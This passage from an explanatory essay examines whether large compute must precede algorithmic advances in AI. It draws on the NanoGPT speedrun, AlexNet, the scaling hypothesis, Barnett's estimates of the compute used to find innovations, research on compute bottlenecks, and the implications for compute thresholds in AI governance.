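| Mid-November 2024 | 5.0 | Much longer stretches of text, with attention limited to nearby words |
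| January 2025 | 2.9 | Lower-precision arithmetic, smaller batches and many small changes |

Later savings were measured in seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists ten changes to the learning method and six engineering changes. The engineering changes together saved about 9 seconds, a third of it from a faster program for attention. *NanoGPT Speedrun*, a set of AI-generated notes, gives a record of under 90 seconds by early 2026, but this figure needs confirmation. If it is right, the time fell 15-fold in the first eight months and only about twofold in the next fourteen. Some of the early gain came from adding techniques that were already public, such as rotary codes, to an old design.

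By early 2025 the number of training tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 14. The cards processed only about a tenth more tokens per second than at the start, so nearly all of the time saved came from needing fewer tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training compute fell from about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to 5 × 10^17, roughly as much as AlexNet's training took.

The contest's volunteers saved a factor of 14 in eight months, while the four newer features that Gundlach and colleagues tested together within the Transformer design saved a factor of only 1.33 to 2.7. The results differ partly because the volunteers tuned everything for one model size and one target, and because Muon came after 2023. Researchers had also had little reason to look for savings at small scale. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's work, one contributor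 notes that methods for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and that few people work on making small budgets go further. Slow progress at small scale may therefore partly reflect a lack of effort.

To test whether the contest's methods also work on a larger model, Jordan scaled up the version of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion weights. At the original size, that version was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 instead of $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a factor of 2.5, so the advantage carried over to a model twelve times larger but did not grow. Jordan expects some of the contest's techniques to stop working at larger scales, especially those that place extra restrictions on the network's outputs.

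## Whether large compute has to come first

The volunteers who cut the training compute of the smallest GPT-2 fourteenfold knew from the start that such a model would work, because OpenAI had already trained it. The Stanford team that reproduced Google's face detector had the same advantage. Perhaps someone has to achieve a result with a large amount of compute before others can find a method that needs less. Or perhaps the first laboratory to achieve it used that much compute only because it had the machines.

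### General methods and growing compute

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers tend to plan as if the compute available to them were fixed, so they build their own understanding of a problem into the program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more compute overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

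Sutton contrasts search and learning with hand-built knowledge. He doesn't compare a large training run with a smaller run of a better learning method, and both would use what he calls general methods. The later image networks that matched AlexNet with 1/44 of the compute are therefore not evidence against his argument. His lesson is about which methods to pursue as compute gets cheaper, and it doesn't establish how much compute any particular result takes.

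*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that Gwern Branwen wrote after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, makes the stronger claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as the Transformer, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more data for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. The essay proposes that training finds the easiest way to reach a low error, which is to memorise when there is little data. A network can store the answers to tens of thousands of additions, but not every calculation in an Internet-scale collection of text. At some point, learning to add takes up less of the network than memorising does. Gwern had once doubted that algorithms would appear just because the hardware existed, but he later concluded that they had.

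The hypothesis assumes that someone has already found an architecture that scales, which is itself an advance in method. Gwern plays this down and thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked too, since Transformers mostly make training more efficient. But without that efficiency, a result may be too expensive to obtain. If the trend for small LSTMs holds, an LSTM would need about 55 times GPT-3's compute to match a Transformer trained on the budget of a notable 2023 model. At Gwern's estimate of around $5 million to train GPT-3, that would have cost more than $250 million.

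Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, looked for the influence of compute in 1,058 research papers. For ImageNet, they compared the error rates of networks with the number of operations in one pass through each network, and found

error ∝ compute^(−0.11)

Halving the error takes about 2^9, or roughly 500, times as much compute, with a confidence interval from about 130 to 15,000 times. Compute explained 43 per cent of the variance in performance. Adding a time trend, as a stand-in for better methods, explained another 12 per cent, and three years of progress improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 11 months, between the 9 and 16 months found in the two studies of image recognition.

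Part of this correlation may arise because researchers give more compute to designs that already look promising. The ImageNet figures also count only the operations in a single pass, so they leave out how long each network trained. Thompson and colleagues point out that better methods may take more compute to find.

### Efficient methods and suitable hardware

Smerity believes that advantages in compute and data "rarely matter in the long run". He thinks researchers often use excess compute as a crutch, and later work trims it away. One of his examples is a collection of word sequences released by Google that took up 24 gigabytes compressed. To search it quickly, he considered wiring together dozens or hundreds of USB drives. By 2018, a desktop computer could learn a richer representation of words in under an hour from a tiny fraction of the text. The efficient method, word2vec, grew out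 of neural language models, so the large effort to count word sequences did not lead to it.

He and Sutton disagree less than their titles suggest. If hardware keeps getting cheaper, general methods will improve, and any one laboratory's lead in compute will soon disappear.

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until about three decades later. Ordinary processors are good at complicated sequences of instructions, but on large matrix multiplications they spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. Companies and laboratories built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but these had no mass market. Graphics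 cards, developed for video games, happened to do the right kind of arithmetic.

On this account, neural networks lacked the right kind of hardware more than a large amount of it. AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards, fits the account well, as does the Stanford replication, whose designers adapted Google's network to suit graphics cards. Hooker also cites the replication, but says it used two processor cores and four graphics cards. The replication used three servers, each with two four-core processors and four graphics cards, so the contrast with Google's 16,000 cores is smaller than Hooker states.

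Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Early networks also lacked better training methods, not just better hardware. Karpathy rebuilt an early digit reader and showed that newer methods would have helped even on a workstation from 1989.

### Old methods run harder

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, debated how suddenly AI might advance. They called a sudden advance "foom". They disagreed partly about whether progress comes mainly from new insights or from applying known methods more vigorously. People still argue about whose view the history of deep learning supports.

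The case for Hanson's view rests on AlexNet. It used convolution, rectified units and backpropagation, which had all been invented earlier, but training so deep a network required graphics cards. Supporters of this view ask for one important result that was achieved without large compute.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply with a thought experiment in which someone sends either modern graphics cards or modern research papers back to 2008. They expect that researchers with only the cards would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because thinking up experiments, writing the code and analysing the results takes longer than waiting for training to finish. They think researchers with the papers could have connected the graphics cards of the day and trained a small GPT model within a year. They also argue that working out how to scale up a method is itself an advance in method, and that if compute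 were the main limit, the richest companies and governments would own all the best models.

GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about 4,000 times as much as AlexNet. By a rough calculation, a thousand GTX 580 cards, released in 2010, could have done that arithmetic in six weeks at a third of their peak speed, if the links between them were fast enough and the model fitted in their memory. GPT-3 would have taken the same cards about 19 years. Knowing the recipe might therefore have brought GPT-2 forward by most of a decade, but not GPT-3.

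The video-game player DQN needed so little arithmetic that one ordinary processor core, running at a fifth of its peak speed, could have done it in just over two weeks. Hanson's side can also answer the challenge, and AlexNet is a better example for it than DQN, since similar networks on graphics cards had already won image contests in 2011. AlexNet did depend on one recent idea, dropout.

### The cases under each meaning of "necessary"

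Large compute could be necessary because no method works with less, because nobody at the time knew a method that did, or because finding the method took many large experiments. The well-known results compare as follows:

| Result | Did any later method need less? | Did a method of the time need less? | Compute used to find the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face detector | Unknown, though three servers were enough | Unknown, though 30 machines were enough | Unknown |
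| AlexNet | Yes, 44 times less by 2019 | No known example | Unknown |
| DQN | It needed little from the start | It needed little from the start | Unknown |
| Word vectors | Yes, word2vec took a ninth of the core-hours | Yes, word2vec only left out a layer | Unknown |
| Neural Architecture Search | Yes, at least 3,000 times less | Yes, for language models | About 2 × 10^21 FLOP, the search itself |
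| Transformer | It needed less than earlier systems | It needed less than earlier systems | At least 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| AlphaGo Zero | Probably, to judge by KataGo | No known example | Unknown |
| GPT-3 | Yes, about 3 times less by a 2022 formula | Possible, but nobody knew how | Unknown |

The GPT-3 entry comes from the formula that the Chinchilla team fitted to its training runs. The formula gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. It gives the same loss for a model with 15 billion weights trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which would take about 10^23 FLOP. That is a third of GPT-3's compute, but still more than 200,000 times AlexNet's.

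Later savings are weak evidence of what the first team could have done. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way" to it. Wiener also thought the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Gwern applies this to AI and adds that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists. The Stanford team already knew the problem could be solved and had Google's design to work from.

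Experiments at Google and Stanford are a problem for the view that compute comes first, because extra compute did not help in them without a suitable method. On Google's cluster, other methods produced worse face detectors in the same machine time, and Stanford's larger network scored lower than its smaller one.

A defender of the scaling hypothesis can answer that it covers only architectures that scale, and that these did not. This is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test in advance, because researchers usually learn whether an architecture scales by training it with more compute.

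The hardware may also be in place long before anyone uses it. In an interview quoted by Gwern, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, recalls that the ideas already existed but that data and compute were missing, and finally the conviction that combining them would work. Gwern argued that by 2020 Google and DeepMind had the machines and the money for a model like GPT-3 but did not believe in the approach. If this is right, access to compute came first, but OpenAI differed from them by deciding to risk its compute on one method.

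### The compute used to find a method

Most of the last column in the table is blank because researchers rarely report their trial runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made a first attempt to fill this gap for language models. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, he added up the compute of all the training runs in the paper that introduced it. Some examples are:

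| Innovation | Year | Compute in the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many cards | 2019 | negligible |
| Rotary position codes | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| Chinchilla's rule for model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| FlashAttention, a faster program for attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
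| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of arithmetic. Eight of these change only how the hardware carries out a calculation, so the result stays the same and a short test is enough. Some of the tests still needed a lot of hardware, and one needed the speed of nearly 500 Nvidia H100 cards.

Each of the other 27 innovations used more compute than training AlexNet. Seven used more than 10^23 FLOP, and the experiments on predicting several tokens at once used more than GPT-3's training. The Transformer's experiments used about five times as much compute as its final training run, based on Epoch AI's figure for that run. The ratio is less than two with the higher figure of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) takes from the Transformer paper.

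Excluding the nine negligible cases, compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.3-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar, so researchers were also spending more. The largest training runs grew faster still, roughly fourfold a year, so experiments became smaller relative to the models they were meant to improve.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. GPT-2's training compute, 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, would have been enough for 20 of the 36. He estimated that a limit of eight H100 cards would also have allowed about half. This result is weaker because 13 of the innovations have no hardware figure. Those 13 include ten of the twelve that used more than 10^22 FLOP, and experiments that large usually ran on large clusters.

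These totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale, so researchers used at least this much compute. Barnett points out that the innovations may have required less, because researchers short of compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. The study supports the view that discovering a modern method usually takes far more compute than AlexNet did, but often much less than training a leading model.

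### Whether experiments limit research

If finding new methods takes compute, a shortage of it could hold research back no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of AI companies. In their first model, a company picks the cheapest mix of research compute K and staff H for the research it wants to do:

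ln(K/H) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute, for instance by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, adding researchers without more compute eventually achieves little. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

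The second model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even as each operation gets cheaper. The estimate from this model was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, it would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

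The data aren't enough to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The staff figures also include people who don't do research.

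Whether large compute has to come first depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests that use a thousandth of the compute of a full-size run are reliable, researchers can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-size run. Such tests are less reliable for innovations whose benefits depend on scale, such as the Transformer.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep speeding up progress without any growth in compute or staff. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual increase at around 9 per cent since the launch of AI coding agents, and rising. A shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the effect,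 but they list the share of laboratories' spending that goes to experiments among the biggest unknowns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same feedback but leaves out this possible bottleneck.

### What follows for limits on training compute

Governments can use training compute as a rough sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a rule under which states would ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP and monitor all large clusters of AI chips. As methods improve, developers can train a model of given ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold would permit increasingly capable models. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. Such monitoring would become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous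 model.

How quickly this happens depends on the rate of progress, for which Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today and the threshold is 10^25, the level above which the European Commission presumes systemic risk. Eight H100 cards could perform 10^23 FLOP in about a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Yearly fall in compute | Time to fall to 10^25 FLOP | Time to fall to 10^23 FLOP |
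|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (public recipes and data) | 5.1 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The 60-fold rate describes catching up with an existing model, so it probably doesn't apply to one that nobody has trained yet. A ban that prevented the first such model would leave latecomers without a model to copy. Some past progress also depended on growing budgets, which a ban would limit.

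But a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not stop the research itself. Each of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier study used less than a twentieth of that amount. Sanderson and colleagues tested methods on small language models. The ones that help at any scale, such as rotary position embeddings, together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Methods that the researchers expected to help only in large runs made the small models worse, and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't prevent it. For this reason Barnett thinks that a lasting ban would also have to restrict research on general AI capabilities, which is harder to verify than the location of chips.

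A compute threshold could still delay the first appearance of a new capability. It would most affect a capability like GPT-3's, which first appeared in the largest training run of its year, and would barely affect one like DQN's. The delay matters because a trained model is much harder to control than a training run. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics cards, but a few are enough to run the model, and nobody can yet prove to other states that every copy has been deleted.

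Delay has risks too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours preparing to steer or restrain AI development, but warns that restrictions could concentrate power or let authoritarian governments gain ground. It also warns of "overhangs", in which progress builds up during a restriction and then arrives before society has adapted. If methods became three times as efficient each year during a five-year ban on large runs, the first large run afterwards would be 243 times as efficient, even without better chips.
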